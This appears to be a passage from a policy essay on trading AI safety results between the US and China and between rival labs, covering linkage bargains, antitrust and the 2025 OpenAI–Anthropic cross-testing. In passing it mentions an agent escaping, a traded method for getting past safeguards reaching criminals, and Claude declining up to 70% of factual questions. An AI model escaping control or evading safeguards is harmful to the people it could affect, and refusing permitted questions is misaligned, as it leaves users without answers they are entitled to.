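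Some Americans who support the talks have given the Chinese another reason to be suspicious. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), former American officials argue that the talks would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. This argument may help persuade sceptics in Congress, but a Chinese official who reads it will hesitate to describe a serious accident.

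The main American fear is losing the lead in AI. Bessent warned before the September summit that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). After Shenzhen, he described the American lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models that attackers were using. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve that lead. White House adviser Michael Kratsios supported dialogue but warned against letting it drift towards global governance.

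Officials who think this way see any help to a rival as very harmful, so they will treat more safety results as concessions, including some that are worth giving away. If they really believe that nothing else would matter, no offer from China could persuade them to share anything that would narrow the gap. Their fear is reasonable for an elicitation method that could improve a rival's models, but much less so for a warning that an agent has escaped.

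### When linkage could help both sides

Linkage helps when the holder would lose by sharing for nothing. Suppose again that the holder loses 4 by giving up its lead, so sharing the technique leaves it 1 worse off overall. The rival could offer a tariff cut that leaves the rival 1 worse off and the holder 3 better off. Neither country would make its concession alone, but together the two concessions benefit both.

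| | Holder | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| Technique alone | −1 | +5 |
| Tariff cut alone | +3 | −1 |
| Both | +2 | +4 |

A government that refused all linkage would miss this deal. Chip controls are a much harder case because relaxing them may harm the United States far more than a tariff cut would harm China. If Washington loses 10 from the concession and gains 5 from China's safety commitments, the combined deal leaves it 5 worse off. Washington can also overestimate how much its offer is worth to China. Bessent said Chinese companies had placed few orders for the H200, the best Nvidia chip they can buy under licence, while China tries to develop its own chips. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the larger disputes over AI chips and export controls remained open after the November meeting.

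Safety results can also lose their bargaining value. The monthly number of Chinese papers on the safety of advanced AI rose by about 60% between June 2025 and April 2026, according to Concordia AI figures that Thorbecke cites. As Chinese researchers learn more for themselves, they will have less reason to make concessions for American findings. While a country holds out for larger concessions, its rival may discover the technique on its own, after running unsafe tests that sharing the technique would have prevented.

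Countries could also trade one kind of safety information for another, much as WHO members share virus samples in return for vaccines. China might report on its testing accidents if the United States did the same, or each might explain how it tests models for hacking ability. If one side stopped, the other could stop too, which would give both a reason to continue. An unrelated dispute, such as one over soybeans, wouldn't have to interrupt the exchange, though a government that was angry enough could still end it.

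Even a deal that benefits both governments can harm other countries. Suppose the United States gave China a working method for getting past a widely used model's safeguards in exchange for rare-earth minerals. If the method leaked, criminals could use it against hospitals in Kenya or Brazil, which had gained nothing from the deal. Before trade negotiators consider what to offer, security experts should therefore decide which details are too dangerous to share.

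### Companies that test each other's models

Rival companies face a similar choice when they find problems in each other's models. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's publicly available models, and each relaxed some of the safeguards outside the model itself so the tests would work. They published the results in August.

Anthropic and OpenAI each published findings that reflected well on the other in some respects. Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 model behaved at least as well as its own models in its simulated tests, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to cooperate with harmful requests. OpenAI found that the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, while its own reasoning models answered more of them and made more mistakes.

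The exchange didn't require much bargaining. The models were already on sale, so neither company had to reveal an unreleased product, and both got a check from skilled people with a reason to look for faults. A commercial dispute that began at about the same time didn't end the exchange. Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's ordinary access to Claude, claiming OpenAI had broken its terms of service, but said it would continue to allow access for safety evaluations. The two companies thus kept safety work separate from their dispute, as Thorbecke recommends for governments.

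Testing models before release would be more useful, because the developer could still fix what the tester found. But a competitor doing the testing would see what the developer was about to sell. A company might then refuse to be tested unless it got equal access in return, and the company with the weaker model would gain more from the exchange. An outside evaluator could test both models and tell each company about its own model's faults without showing it the other's product.

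Companies can bargain with governments over access too. If no law requires a developer to let a safety institute test its unreleased models, the developer can credibly threaten to withdraw that access when it dislikes a new rule or an unflattering report. It would lose some goodwill and free expert testing, but it might accept that. A legal duty to provide access would remove the threat, at least for companies within the government's jurisdiction.

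Competition law gives companies another reason not to trade safety results for commercial favours. By September 2026, some companies were openly discussing slowing development. Thorbecke reports that OpenAI's chief scientist had called for voluntary slowdowns until companies established shared safety standards, and that Anthropic had said in June that slowing down would probably be good.

On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, which develops the Grok models. They alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting an AI slowdown, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (September 2026). The subscribers will have to show that an agreement existed, and public statements alone may not be enough.

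The companies disagree about how much competition law hinders cooperation on safety. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the US government for a narrow exemption for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman said safety work didn't need to wait for one. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), most of the competition lawyers and other experts who responded opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

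Exchanging test results is easier to defend than agreeing to slow down, because it can help both companies sell safer products. Customers lose something when competitors jointly delay their products. But when a company shares a finding only if a rival promises to postpone a model, the exchange starts to resemble what the subscribers allege. Companies can lower that risk by publishing their findings, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025, and by keeping prices and release dates out of their safety discussions.
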